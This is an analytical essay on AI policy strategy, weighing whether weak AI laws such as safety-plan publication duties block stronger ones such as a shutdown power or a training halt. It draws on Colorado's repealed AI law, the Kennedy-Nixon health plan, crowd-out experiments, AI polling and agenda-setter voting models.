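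The philosophers disagree about how people should treat their own future conduct, so the matter is simpler for a campaigner, who is planning around other people's. An editor who knows the professor's habits should ask somebody else, whatever the professor ought to do. Likewise, a campaigner can believe that legislators would be wrong to reject a shutdown law and still plan on the assumption that they will. Legislators can't use this reasoning so freely, because a member with the deciding vote who calls a law unattainable may only mean that he intends to vote against it.

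Elections put legislators in a position closer to the campaigner's, because they have to predict what future members will do. A chair who refuses a weak law in 2027 in the hope of a strong one in 2029 can plan her own work, but she may be relying on people who have not yet been elected.

### Laws that do not last

A majority in Colorado did pass a demanding AI law in 2024. It covered "high-risk" systems that influence important decisions about people, such as hiring. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), it called for risk assessment programs, impact assessments, and reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI. Lawmakers started trying to revise it almost at once, as CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* recounts.

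The law was due to take effect on June 30, 2026, but Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the US Justice Department challenged it in court. On April 27 a federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Less than three weeks later, before any court had settled the dispute, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that drops all three of those requirements. Companies must instead tell people when automated tools play a significant part in important decisions about them, and give them further explanation after an unfavorable result. People also gain some limited rights. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). The privacy group EPIC complained that the change removed "many important safety and testing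 requirements", Broadband Breakfast reported.

By vote count, the stronger law was attainable in 2024, but it was gone before it took effect. The two years between its signing and its start date gave opponents time to organize, and companies that had not yet paid to comply had good reason to keep fighting it.

The risk that a strong law will be cut back can change whether a weak law is worth accepting. Suppose a strong law is worth 10 points and has a 30 percent chance of passing, while a weak law that rules it out is worth 2 points. If the strong law is sure to last, refusing the weak law to pursue it is worth 0.3 × 10, or 3 points, which makes refusing the better choice. But if half of all strong laws are reduced to the weak version before they take effect, refusing is worth 0.3 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2), or 1.8 points, and the weak law is slightly better, provided it lasts.

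One state's experience doesn't show how often this happens. Leicht observes in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that legislators usually find it hard to repeal as much as they pass, except on extremely partisan subjects. AI regulation may be becoming such a subject. It is also unclear whether Colorado would have a notice law today if it had not first passed something stricter. Companies may have accepted the duty to give notice because the 2024 law was worse for them, in which case that law achieved something even though it didn't last.

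### Laws that come too late

A strong measure can become unworkable while its supporters are still gathering votes. Barnett examines how this could happen to a plan for restraining AI. Under the plan, governments would:

- ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computation
- gather AI chips into monitored data centers
- restrict research that would make the limit useless
- let rival countries check that they are complying.

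Barnett lists fifteen developments that would make the plan harder or impossible to carry out. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse. Two of these concern better methods of building AI, which can't be unlearned. The other three are creating a catastrophically dangerous model, releasing one, and releasing models that can operate and spread without human help. Six more developments would be difficult to reverse, such as the spread of AI chips to places where governments can't track them. He considers the remaining four reversible, and three of these are political: the influence of AI companies, the refusal of states to accept inspections, and a lack of enforcement.

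Better methods reduce the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model would need 100,000 chips today, then after three years at the lower rate, about 3,700 chips could train it in the same time. At the higher rate, a single chip would be more than enough. Neither rate has to continue, but the gap between them shows how uncertain it is when a limit on computation would stop working.

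Political support may be moving the other way. Barnett thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive inspections today but might accept them if they came to fear a race to catastrophe. The United States and the Soviet Union deeply distrusted each other but still agreed to invasive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties. The best moment for a strong measure therefore depends on two chances that move in opposite directions, as these invented figures illustrate.

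| Year | Chance that the measure still works technically | Chance that governments would adopt a workable one | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |
| 2029 | 70% | 20% | 14% |
| 2031 | 40% | 40% | 16% |
| 2033 | 10% | 60% | 6% |

An advocate who waits for public opinion to catch up does well until 2031 and badly after that. In reality, advocates wouldn't have the table, so they wouldn't know the date in advance. Barnett stresses that there are no clear points of no return, since no one knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before training a model what it will be able to do. He therefore recommends acting early.

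Much of what he recommends is weak compared with a halt. He wants governments to track chips, keep chip manufacturing in few hands, and make developers report incidents, their stocks of hardware and their models' capabilities. In the table, if chip tracking kept the technical chance at 70 percent until 2031, the chance of both conditions holding in that year would rise from 16 to 28 percent. Such a measure would keep a halt attainable for longer, which is the opposite of crowding it out. Requiring companies to publish safety plans would do less, although it could help officials notice when a company was close to building something dangerous.

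Barnett gives no probabilities, and his ratings of reversibility are judgments. MIRI wants a worldwide halt, so its researchers have reason to stress how soon the chance might disappear. Still, it is hard to dispute that a model's release is harder to reverse than voters' views on inspections, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

### Mistakes about what is possible

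Companies that would prefer a publication law to a shutdown law gain if legislators believe the shutdown law can't pass. Barnett notes that people who lead AI companies tend to believe in the benefits of advanced AI and stand to profit from it, and he expects them to lobby against restraint. A company's self-serving forecast that a bill will fail may still be well informed, because the company may be planning to spend heavily to defeat it.

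Pessimism about a law can cause it to fail. Suppose ten legislators would each work for a shutdown law only if they thought it had at least a 30 percent chance of passing. If they start out hopeful, all ten work for it and it has a 40 percent chance, which justifies their hope. If they start out discouraged, nobody works for it and it has no chance, so its failure seems to confirm that it was impossible. A lobbyist who persuaded them not to try could then claim to have predicted the result.

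This is why a better way to estimate a bill's chances is to ask legislators privately whether they would vote for it if it reached the floor, rather than whether it will pass. Their predictions may reflect only one another's pessimism. If enough of them say they would vote for it, the obstacle is that nobody has brought it to the floor.

Sincere and disinterested forecasts can also go wrong. After Vice President JD Vance rejected safety as the theme of international AI summits, Leicht argued that nothing was pushing politicians to prioritize AI safety. Voters approved of safety rules in polls but didn't consider the subject a priority, neither party had adopted it in its platform, and the policies cost too much to pass quietly with bipartisan support. He saw little hope that Democrats would make it a priority in 2026 or 2028. Yet by the November 2026 exit poll, AI and data centers had become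 a major concern for many voters. Those voters may have been thinking about jobs or electricity bills rather than safety, so the poll doesn't refute Leicht's argument, but it suggests that an estimate of what voters care about can become outdated within one election cycle.

Supporters of strong measures make the opposite mistake. An organization that raises money to win a ban has an incentive to believe the ban can be won, and its staff mostly talk to people who agree. If they put p at 0.5 when it is really 0.1, they will oppose weak laws they ought to accept.

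### Kennedy and Nixon's health plan

During the 2009 health insurance debate, several journalists urged Democrats to settle for a weaker bill, citing the example of Senator Edward Kennedy. They said that Kennedy turned down a plan from President Richard Nixon in the 1970s because he wanted a stronger one, and that he later called this his greatest regret.

Nixon wanted to require employers to provide health insurance, while Kennedy had been campaigning for a national system since 1969. In 1974 Kennedy and Wilbur Mills, who chaired the House committee responsible for taxes, proposed compulsory insurance funded by payroll taxes and general revenue, according to KFF Health News' *A Timeline of Kennedy’s Health Care Achievements And Disappointments*. WBUR's *Kennedy's 40 Year Push for Universal Coverage* (2009) describes what followed. Aides to Kennedy and Nixon secretly looked for a compromise,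 but Kennedy never agreed to the employer requirement. Nixon and Mills tried to pass a bill without him. Nixon resigned on the day a committee was due to vote on it, and a scandal ended Mills's influence a few months later.

The Richard Nixon Foundation's *More On Ted Kennedy, Nixon, And Health Care* says Kennedy held out because he expected a plan more to his liking under a Democratic president. The foundation exists to promote Nixon's reputation, so its account of Kennedy's motives needs some caution. A Democrat, Jimmy Carter, did take office in 1977, but the stronger plan still failed. *An excerpt from the just released book, The Outlier, by Kai Bird* recounts that Carter wanted to expand coverage in steps, which Kennedy called "a recipe for failure". Kennedy objected that Congress would have to fight the same battle at every step. The two men negotiated a compromise in 1979 that the sociologist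 Jill Quadagno thinks might have worked, but the weak economy and the hostage crisis in Iran overtook it.

The health policy scholar Paul Starr said in HuffPost's *When Kennedy Nearly Achieved The "Cause Of His Life"* that Democrats made "a great mistake" in 1974 by not eagerly embracing Nixon's plan. The later failures support his view insofar as they suggest the stronger plan was less attainable than Kennedy believed, but they don't show that Nixon's plan would have passed with Kennedy's help. Stuart Altman, the Nixon aide in the secret talks, recalled that every major lobbying group supported reform but tried to kill any compromise it liked less than its own plan. Unions were already calling Kennedy a sellout. If his support would have given Nixon's plan only a 1 in 4 chance of passing, then by refusing he gave up only a quarter of the plan's value in expectation.

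The story of Kennedy's regret is also less certain than the people who told it in 2009 suggested. According to Daily Kos, a left-wing political blog, Kennedy's biographer Adam Clymer considered it "largely bogus". Clymer said Kennedy was sorry that the two sides had failed to agree, not that he had conceded too little. But the blog also reports Kennedy saying in June 2003 that in retrospect he would have taken a deal with Nixon. Another Daily Kos post quotes a 2004 *Boston Globe* article in which he wondered whether Democrats should have accepted the plan.

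Kennedy's later conduct is better evidence of what he concluded. In the 1980s he turned to smaller bills, such as one that lets people who leave a job keep their insurance if they pay for it. Rashi Fein, who had helped write his 1978 bill, testified against this approach. Fein remembered Kennedy agreeing that a universal system would be better but saying, "I will not hold hostage those people who can be helped today".

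The same history also contains evidence for the critics of partial measures. Supporters of Medicare, the insurance program for older Americans that Congress created in 1965, meant it as a first step toward covering everyone. But it soon cost more than anybody had projected, and Kennedy's aide Stan Jones found that members of Congress brought this up whenever he asked them to extend it. Jones came to think that starting with the elderly was a strategic mistake, because they are the most expensive people to insure.

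People who accept a partial measure can also lose control of what it becomes. In June 2003 Kennedy angered fellow Democrats by backing a limited bill to cover prescription drugs under Medicare. Espo (2003) reported that he called it "a major down payment" and promised to improve it later. By November, Republican leaders had rewritten the bill to open Medicare to competition from private insurers, and Kennedy was urging the Senate to stop it.

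## Evidence on whether weak measures reduce support for strong ones

In some experiments, support for a strict rule falls by as much as 20 points on a 100-point scale after people hear about a milder measure, while in others it barely changes or rises. These results are evidence about q, the chance that a strong measure passes if the legislature adopts a weak one.

Most of the experiments concern environmental policy. Researchers choose at random what each person reads, so a common cause such as worried voters can't explain the result, as it could in a comparison between countries. The main weakness of these experiments is that they record opinions about hypothetical policies, usually within minutes of the reading.

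### Voluntary programs by companies

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether companies can prevent strict rules by making modest changes voluntarily. Their subjects were members of the public, environmental activists and government officials. On each issue, subjects gave their opinion of a strict rule, such as a ban on selling bluefin tuna, before and after reading that companies had taken voluntary steps.

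The steps varied in whether all the companies in the industry took part or only half, and in whether the change they made was large or small. Tuna companies, for example, agreed to stay out of either 40 or 20 percent of the waters where tuna live. The table shows how many points support for the strict rule fell on a scale from 0 to 100, counting only the first scenario each person read on an issue.

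| Group | People | All companies, large change | All companies, small change | Half the companies, large change | Half the companies, small change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group | 2,374 | 20 | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| Signers of a climate petition | 1,722 | 20 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Government officials | 923 | 12 | 8 | 2 | 1 |

Even committed environmentalists became much less supportive of strict rules when a whole industry acted, but their support hardly fell when half of it did. In a further sample of 608 officials, the last few companies made a large difference. Support for strict rules fell by 2 to 4 points when between half and three quarters of companies took part, by 8 points when 95 percent did, and by 14 points when all of them did.

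This suggests that a weak law could reduce support for stronger ones more than most voluntary programs do, because a law binds every company it covers, while voluntary programs seldom include the whole industry. A publication law that applied to all large AI developers would resemble the industry-wide programs in the table. Voluntary promises with one conspicuous holdout might leave much more demand for regulation.

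In follow-up experiments with about 4,000 American adults, support for strict rules again fell substantially, and people did not distinguish between large and small changes by companies. If voters treat AI laws the same way, a nearly useless law could reduce support for a strong one as much as a fairly good law would.

Still, some loss of support is reasonable. A rule that all new cars must get 60 miles per gallon achieves less if every manufacturer has already promised 50. In the running example, a strong measure that replaces the weak one adds 8 points of protection instead of 10, so a voter who is no longer willing to pay its full price hasn't necessarily become complacent. But this can't explain why the public reacted equally to large and small changes, since a strict rule adds less after a large change than after a small one.

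Many officials took part, but they are not very representative. Only 9 percent of those invited completed the first survey and 6 percent the second, and at least three quarters of the respondents in each worked in local government. Malhotra and colleagues found little difference between levels of government in the first sample, but few of these officials would ever vote on a power to shut down AI systems. The weak measures were also voluntary. People might find a law more reassuring than a promise, or they might take it as a sign that the government is prepared to do more.

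By contrast, Dana and Nadler's *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) reports that a company's announcement of a change could increase public support for a law requiring it. Its two studies covered practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, and the effect depended on people's political orientation.

The two findings may be compatible, because they concern different kinds of law. Dana and Nadler asked about laws requiring other companies to do what some had already chosen to do. Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules that went well beyond the voluntary change, such as a ban on genetically modified food after companies had agreed to label it. A company's announcement may persuade people that a practice is affordable and that everyone should adopt it, but also that anything stricter is unnecessary. If so, AI companies' voluntary safety plans would have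 helped California pass a law requiring such plans, but might make it harder to pass a law creating a shutdown power. This is a conjecture, because the experiments also differ in other ways.

### A mild policy beside a costly one

In another set of American experiments, respondents imagined they were policymakers deciding whether to adopt a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some could choose only between the tax and doing nothing. Others could adopt the tax, a default that enrolled households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out, both, or neither.

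In the first experiment, with 201 people, 70 percent adopted the tax when it was the only policy available, and 55 percent did when the default was also available. A repeat with 800 people found smaller declines, from 72 to 63 percent with the same description of the tax and from 46 to 38 percent when the description stressed its cost to consumers. Neither of these smaller declines was statistically significant on its own.

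Another version of the experiment tested whether people turned against the tax simply because they disliked adopting two policies at once. It gave some people a default for retirement savings instead of one for electricity. Support for the tax was 44 percent with or without the savings default, whereas the electricity default reduced it from 45 to 26 percent. In this experiment, the weak policy reduced support for the strong one only when both addressed the same problem. This is evidence against a broad form of the fixed-appetite view, in which any new policy uses up tolerance for all the others.

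The experiments that came closest to passing two laws in sequence asked people to decide on one policy before they learned about the other.

| Respondents | Support for the tax, deciding on it first | Support for the tax, deciding on the default first |
|---|---|---|
| General sample | 61% | 43% |
| Public policy graduates | 76% | 59% |
| Later general sample | 70% | 60% |

Most people who considered the default before the tax chose to adopt it, so they had already approved a weak measure when they reached the tax. Starting with the tax did not reduce support for the default, which suggests that people weren't merely tired of approving things. Support fell by about as much among the graduates as among the general public, even though more than half of the graduates had held jobs in which they influenced public policy.

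Two explanations removed the effect in the later experiment. When people learned how little the default would cut emissions, 72 percent supported the tax, about the same as when they considered the tax first. Explaining that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes raised support to 73 percent. Neither explanation made people noticeably less willing to adopt the default.

The sponsor of a publication law could try something similar by saying that the law will reduce risk only slightly. In the experiment, telling people this did not reduce support for the weak measure. However, they read the correction just before deciding on the tax, whereas voters would have to remember it for years while companies that oppose a stronger law told them the existing one was working.

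These experiments also leave out almost everything that could increase appetite for safety. An imaginary policy doesn't train officials, create an industry of auditors or uncover incidents, and respondents learned nothing from it between the first decision and the second. Because the experiments can detect immediate complacency but not gradual learning, they are likely to make weak measures look more harmful than they are over several years.

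### Personal effort and a sense of progress

People may also support a strong policy less when they think about the steps they have already taken themselves. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan ran a national campaign to save electricity. About four years later, the political scientist Seth Werfel surveyed some 12,000 people there. According to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*, half of the respondents read about the campaign and ticked off the energy-saving actions they had taken. The others either read about the campaign without a checklist or read nothing.

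People who received the checklist were about 13 percent less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, according to Stanford News' *Stanford graduate student finds that emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can* (2017). Werfel later sent the checklist to about 200 people who had not received it the first time. Those who ticked the most boxes had the largest drop in support for government action.

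In *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy when sufficient progress is perceived* (2017), he attributed this to people feeling that they had already done enough. A checklist with only one very easy action had no effect, as expected if this explanation is right. He also tested whether people turned against the tax because they felt morally good about themselves, but the result was inconclusive. In another version, people who ticked a box saying that recycling was important became 15 percent less likely to support the tax, and the effect was largest among those who said they cared most about the environment.

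The result for the single easy action suggests that a publication law would do little to reduce support for stronger measures if voters saw how little it required. But people in the experiments on voluntary programs reacted as strongly to small changes as to large ones, which suggests the opposite. The results may differ because people know how much effort it takes to turn off a light, but not whether closing 20 percent of tuna waters is a lot. Few voters could judge the contents of an AI safety plan, so the tuna result probably applies better to a publication law.

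Landcare Research's *Crowding out*, a New Zealand study of 1,846 owners of small rural properties, found a similar effect. Reading about the importance of individual action reduced support for climate policy in the agricultural sector, but had less effect on support for policies to protect biodiversity.

But Sparkman, Attari and Weber, in *Moderating spillover* (2021), found that thinking about one's own sustainable behavior rarely reduced support for climate policy and could increase it. Support fell only when people read that individuals, rather than industry, would bear the policy's costs. Werfel had asked about a tax, and support for the carbon tax in the American experiments recovered when people learned that it need not leave them paying more overall.

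If the burden on respondents is what matters, strong AI laws have an advantage, because most of their burden would fall on a few companies. That advantage could disappear if people came to depend on AI systems at work and expected to lose them under a shutdown power. Support could also fall even when rules target companies, as it did for the strict rules in the experiments on voluntary programs, although those questions warned people about lost jobs and higher prices.

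In studies of interventions that change one kind of environmental behavior, the average effect on other environmental behavior and on support for policies is close to zero. *Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover* (Maki et al., 2019) combined 77 results from 22 such studies. People's intentions to do more rose by 0.17 standard deviations, a small amount, but their actual behavior fell by 0.03 and their support for policies by 0.01, both negligible. An average near zero could still conceal substantial effects in opposite directions, and the studies looked at changes in individuals' behavior, not at weak laws.

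Voting for a weak law could make a legislator more likely to support a stronger one, the opposite of crowd-out, but experiments on the foot-in-the-door technique give little reason to expect a large effect. The technique starts with a small request to make someone more likely to agree to a larger one, perhaps because they start to see themselves as the kind of person who helps. A legislator who voted for a publication law might similarly come to feel committed to AI safety. When Arthur Beaman and colleagues reviewed about fifteen years of experiments in 1983, however, they found that the average effect was small and that nearly half of the studies showed no effect or the reverse.

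Newer research has not settled the question. *Unpacking the side effects of social norm nudges* (Picard and Banerjee, 2026) notes growing evidence that environmental nudges affect behavior they were not aimed at. But Schwaiger, Holzknecht and colleagues (October 2025) called evidence about support for policies scarce when they presented a project of 55 studies on the subject.

### Whether concern is a fixed pool

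The fixed-appetite view would be easier to believe if people had a fixed amount of concern about AI. Some critics of catastrophic warnings assume this when they argue that talk of human extinction distracts the public from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the argument in 2025 in three experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms, or emphasized its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic threats made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

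This counts against the idea that each worry about AI displaces another. It is weaker evidence about safety appetite, because people can worry more without giving anything up. Someone can become more afraid of both discrimination and catastrophe and still be willing to accept the burden of only one law. The headlines also described dangers, whereas a weak law gives people a reason to think that somebody is dealing with them. A closer test would have participants read that the government had just passed a publication law, then measure their concern and their support for a shutdown power.

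### Competition between options in an AI poll

The AI Policy Institute, a US research and polling organization, came closer to this subject in June 2026, when it asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies (*AI Toplines*, 2026). Three of the pairs were drawn from the same three options. The first was to leave AI systems unregulated and hold users responsible for illegal activity. The second was to temporarily ban building systems more powerful than existing ones, until research proved they would be safe. The third was to require companies to adopt guardrails, meaning safety measures and security standards for their most advanced models.

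| Options offered | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Ban or guardrails | 21% | 66% |

Support for the ban was 42 points lower when the alternative was guardrails. This difference could arise without anyone changing their mind, so it doesn't prove that a moderate law reduces support for a strict one. Leaving aside people who were unsure, 100 voters with the following fixed rankings would produce all three results.

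| Ranking, from best to worst | Voters |
|---|---|
| Guardrails, ban, no regulation | 55 |
| Ban, guardrails, no regulation | 24 |
| Guardrails, no regulation, ban | 12 |
| No regulation, guardrails, ban | 9 |

In this invented electorate, 79 voters prefer the ban to no regulation and 24 prefer it to guardrails, which matches the percentages among voters in the poll who expressed a preference. The whole difference comes from the 55 voters in the first row, who always considered the ban better than nothing and worse than guardrails. They express one opinion or the other depending on which question they are asked.

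The poll therefore measures competition between options offered at the same time. To measure whether adopting a weaker measure reduces support for a stronger one, a pollster would tell a random half of respondents that a guardrails law had already passed, and compare the two halves' support for a ban.

The rankings suggest one way a guardrails law could reduce support for a ban. After the law passed, the 55 voters might oppose a ban because they would compare it with the new law instead of with no regulation. The ban would lose most of its support without anyone becoming tired or complacent. But voters would by then have seen how the guardrails performed. If a company had complied with all of them and still lost control of a system, many of the 55 might rank the ban first. Some would also accept a ban in addition to guardrails, a combination that none of the pairs offered.

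The guardrails option was also much stronger than a publication law, because it would require companies to prevent their models from helping to create biological weapons and from escaping human control. In other questions, voters preferred government standards to company standards, by 62 to 24 percent, and mandatory safety reviews to voluntary ones, by 65 to 22 percent. People who chose guardrails over a ban might not be satisfied with a law that let each company write its own plan.

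The questions about data centers follow the same pattern. 57 percent of respondents wanted to keep new data centers out of their community when the alternative was data centers with no rules specific to AI, compared with 38 percent when the alternative was data centers with guardrails. The institute's press release, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), describes this as a fall in opposition and claims majority support for the regulated version, but 47 percent chose that version over a ban, a plurality but not a majority. The guardrails in this question also included retraining for workers, so some of the 19-point difference may come from concern about jobs.

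The results also deserve some caution because respondents came from online panels that people choose to join, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute weighted the answers to match the population on characteristics such as age, education and 2024 vote, but weighting can't correct for every way that people who join panels differ from those who don't. The institute gives a margin of error of 4.2 points. In 2023 it paid the polling company YouGov to repeat some of its questions, and it reports that the results were similar.

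The institute also wrote the questions. According to its report, the central questions included the counterargument, but the guardrails option listed the dangers it would address without mentioning any drawbacks. Wording can matter a great deal. In the same poll, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it, yet only 21 percent chose the similar temporary ban over guardrails.

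People can easily support both a weak and a strong measure if nobody makes them choose. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a July 2026 poll of 1,690 adults in which 89 percent wanted companies to publish safety test results and 80 percent wanted the federal government to have the authority to block a risky system. At least 69 percent must therefore have supported both. These measures are close to the publication duty and the shutdown power in the running example. Most of the public evidently doesn't regard them as rivals, although the poll can't show whether people would still want the second after getting the first.

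### From opinions to the chance of passage

A fall in support affects whether a law passes only if it takes support below some threshold, such as a majority. If a publication law reduces support for a shutdown power from 80 percent of voters to 68 percent, most voters still want the power. If only 40 percent wanted it to begin with, it already lacked a majority.

Suppose a strong measure passes whenever more than half of voters support it, and that support without a weak measure is equally likely to be anywhere from 30 to 80 percent. Then p, the strong measure's chance of passing if the legislature refuses the weak one, is 0.6. The table shows what happens if adopting the weak measure reduces support for the strong one by different amounts, using the running example's values of 2 points for the weak measure and 10 for the strong one.

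| Fall in support | q | Value of refusing the weak law | Value of adopting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| 3 points | 0.54 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| 5 points | 0.50 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 12 points | 0.36 | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| 20 points | 0.20 | 6.0 | 3.6 |

The weak law does net harm if it reduces support by more than 5 points. The industry-wide programs reduced support by more than that among both activists and officials, while programs covering half an industry mostly did not. This comparison is rough because the experiments measured average support on a scale rather than the share of people in favor. Even so, the effects in the studies that found larger drops are big enough to matter if public opinion decides whether the strong law passes.

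Public support for a strong measure often doesn't produce a law. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, but at the end of 2026 a federal shutdown power was still only a proposal in Congress. Similarly, Gallup found that 70 percent of Americans opposed building data centers in their communities, the Miami Herald reported, yet statewide bans have been hard to pass. Legislators may doubt that voters care enough about a policy to change their vote over it, and companies can lobby against a popular bill. Industry pledges have also sometimes stopped bills, possibly by persuading a few committee members rather than the public.

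If only a third of strong measures with majority support become law, both probabilities in the table are a third as large. With a 12-point fall in support, p is 0.2 and q is 0.12. Refusing the weak law is then worth 2 points and adopting it is worth about 3, so the same fall in support no longer makes the weak law harmful. No fall in support can make adoption the worse choice when p is only 0.2, as calculated earlier.

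Evidence about public opinion should therefore matter most where voters decide directly. In June 2026, residents of Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban on data centers through a ballot initiative. If a weaker local rule had reduced support for that ban by 12 points, it could have changed the result. In a state legislature, the same shift might matter less than one committee chair's opinion.

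## How a weak measure can block a later, stronger one

A weak law can make a strong one harder to pass even if every voter and legislator still wants what they wanted before. It may take away the legal power to pass the strong law. It may also improve matters enough that the legislator with the deciding vote prefers keeping the weak law to passing the strong one.

### Ceilings and floors

A weak measure can block a stronger one most directly through preemption. A federal rule that sets only a floor lets states require more, but one that sets a ceiling stops them from doing so, even if the rule is weak.

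Suppose that without a federal law, State A would do nothing about AI, State B would require outside audits, and State C would adopt a shutdown power. Audits remove 5 points of risk in the state that requires them, a shutdown power removes 10, and a federal publication duty removes 2.

| Federal law | State A | State B | State C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Publication duty as a floor | 2 | 5 | 10 | 5.7 |
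| Publication duty as a ceiling | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Both federal laws impose the same publication duty, but average protection rises slightly when the duty is a floor and falls by more than half when it is a ceiling. The loss could be larger, because a company that sells in every state may follow the strictest state's rule nationwide to avoid building several versions of its product. In that case, the ceiling would reduce protection from 10 points to 2 in all three states.

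A weak federal law that bars states from passing stronger ones may have no immediate downside if no state was about to pass one, but it also blocks states that might want to act later. Suppose that over the next few years five states each have a 20 percent chance of passing a strong law, and Congress has a 10 percent chance. If those chances are independent, there is about a 71 percent chance that at least one of the six will pass it. Under the weak federal law, only Congress could do so, and the chance drops to 10 percent. Suppose also that a strong law is worth 10 points and the weak one 2, and that companies would follow one state's law nationwide. Refusing the weak law then has an expected value of about 7 points, compared with 2.8 for adopting it. The real gap would be narrower, since a single accident or election can sway several legislatures at once.

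The effect of a federal ceiling also depends on how high it is. A ceiling of 8 points would protect people better on average than no federal law, even though State C would lose 2 points. Companies can also fairly complain that fifty different rules cost more than one and may add little safety. A strict national standard would address that complaint without giving up much protection. A ceiling does harm when it is combined with a weak rule, as it would be under some federal AI proposals.

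### Bargaining with the deciding legislator

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied bodies such as school boards that can offer voters a single budget to accept or reject. If voters reject it, spending goes to a fallback level fixed by law, which might be zero or the previous year's amount. In their model, the board wants the largest budget it can get. They proved that if the fallback is below what the median voter wants, raising it never leads to a larger approved budget and can lead to a smaller one. Voters will accept an extravagant budget to keep the schools open, but they have less reason to do so when the fallback would fund the schools decently.

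The same reasoning applies to safety laws. Suppose we score AI laws by strictness, with no law at 0, a publication law at 2 and a shutdown power at 8. The legislator with the deciding vote wants a law at 4 and votes for any bill at least as close to 4 as the existing law is. The sponsor wants the strictest law that can pass.

| Existing law | Bills she will accept | Strictest law the sponsor can get |
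|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 to 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 to 5 | 5 |
| 4 | Only 4 | 4 |

As in the earlier example of a modest reform, the publication law blocks the shutdown power by bringing the existing law closer to what she wants. If she wants strictness m and the existing law has strictness s, the strictest bill she will accept is 2m − s. Each unit of strictness added to the existing law therefore lowers that limit by one unit.

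The deciding legislator hasn't become complacent, and she is better off because she ends up with a law at 6 instead of 8. Similarly, Romer and Rosenthal found that a large majority of voters may be better off if a school board can raise some tax without asking them, because the board can then no longer threaten them with no spending at all. But if preventing a catastrophe takes a law at 8, the law at 6 won't prevent it, even though the deciding legislator prefers it.

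Oregon provided a test of the theory. A school district's fallback depended on what the district had spent in 1916, so it varied for reasons that had little to do with what current voters wanted. Before 1987 the fallback was often zero or very low. The state then introduced a "safety net", which guaranteed at least the previous year's spending in dollars. *The twilight of the setter*, by Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, found that this sharply limited school boards' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets. But rejecting a school budget has immediate and obvious consequences. A legislator who rejects an AI bill may feel much less pressure, so a bad fallback may give the bill's sponsor less power than it gave a school board.

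The 1978 model also allows only one vote on one subject. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) lets the person who controls the agenda make a series of proposals, each adapted to the policy left by the previous vote. If the range of possible policies is rich enough, she gets her favorite outcome regardless of where the law started, so a weak law would block nothing.

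The contrast suggests that blocking is worst when legislators vote only on how strict AI law should be. A sponsor who can also offer the deciding legislator something else, such as money for her district, has more ways to replace a weak law with a stricter one. But this result requires one person to control the agenda through several votes, and few advocates of strict AI laws have ever controlled a legislature's agenda.

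### When to accept a partial step

The choice is harder if an election will take place after the weak law passes but before the strong one can, because the reformer doesn't know who will hold power afterward. Buisseret and Bernhardt advise reformers to hold back if the people in power after the election are likely to agree with each other, and to act now if they are likely to be deadlocked. An example on the same scale shows why.

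Suppose today's deciding legislator will accept a publication law at 2 and nothing stricter. After the election, either reformers or their opponents will control the agenda, and the new deciding legislator will want the law at either 4 or 0. A law that scores below zero shields AI companies from existing rules.

| After the election | Final law if reformers wait now | Final law if they pass the publication law now |
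|---|---|---|
| Reformers set the agenda, deciding legislator wants 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Reformers set the agenda, deciding legislator wants 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Opponents set the agenda, deciding legislator wants 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Opponents set the agenda, deciding legislator wants 0 | 0 | −2 |

Passing the publication law gains 2 in the two cases of deadlock and loses 2 in the two cases of agreement. The −2 in the last row is the kind of drastic reversal described earlier. So if we count only what happens after the election, the law is worth passing when deadlock is more likely than agreement.

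The publication law also does some good before the election. Suppose reformers have an 80 percent chance of controlling the agenda and, independently, there is an 80 percent chance that the new legislator will want the law at 4. After the election, the average result is 5.12 if the reformers wait and 4.4 if they pass the publication law, so passing it loses them 0.72 a year. Before the election, it gains them 2 a year. If the final law would stand for four years, the publication law is worth passing when the election is more than about 17 months away.

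Buisseret and Bernhardt likewise find that politicians hold back more as an election approaches, because they will soon have another chance to change the law. They note that from 1974 to 2013, members of the US Congress introduced almost 70 percent of each two-year term's bills in the first year. This pattern fits their model, but it could also have a simpler explanation, which is that a bill introduced late has little time to pass.

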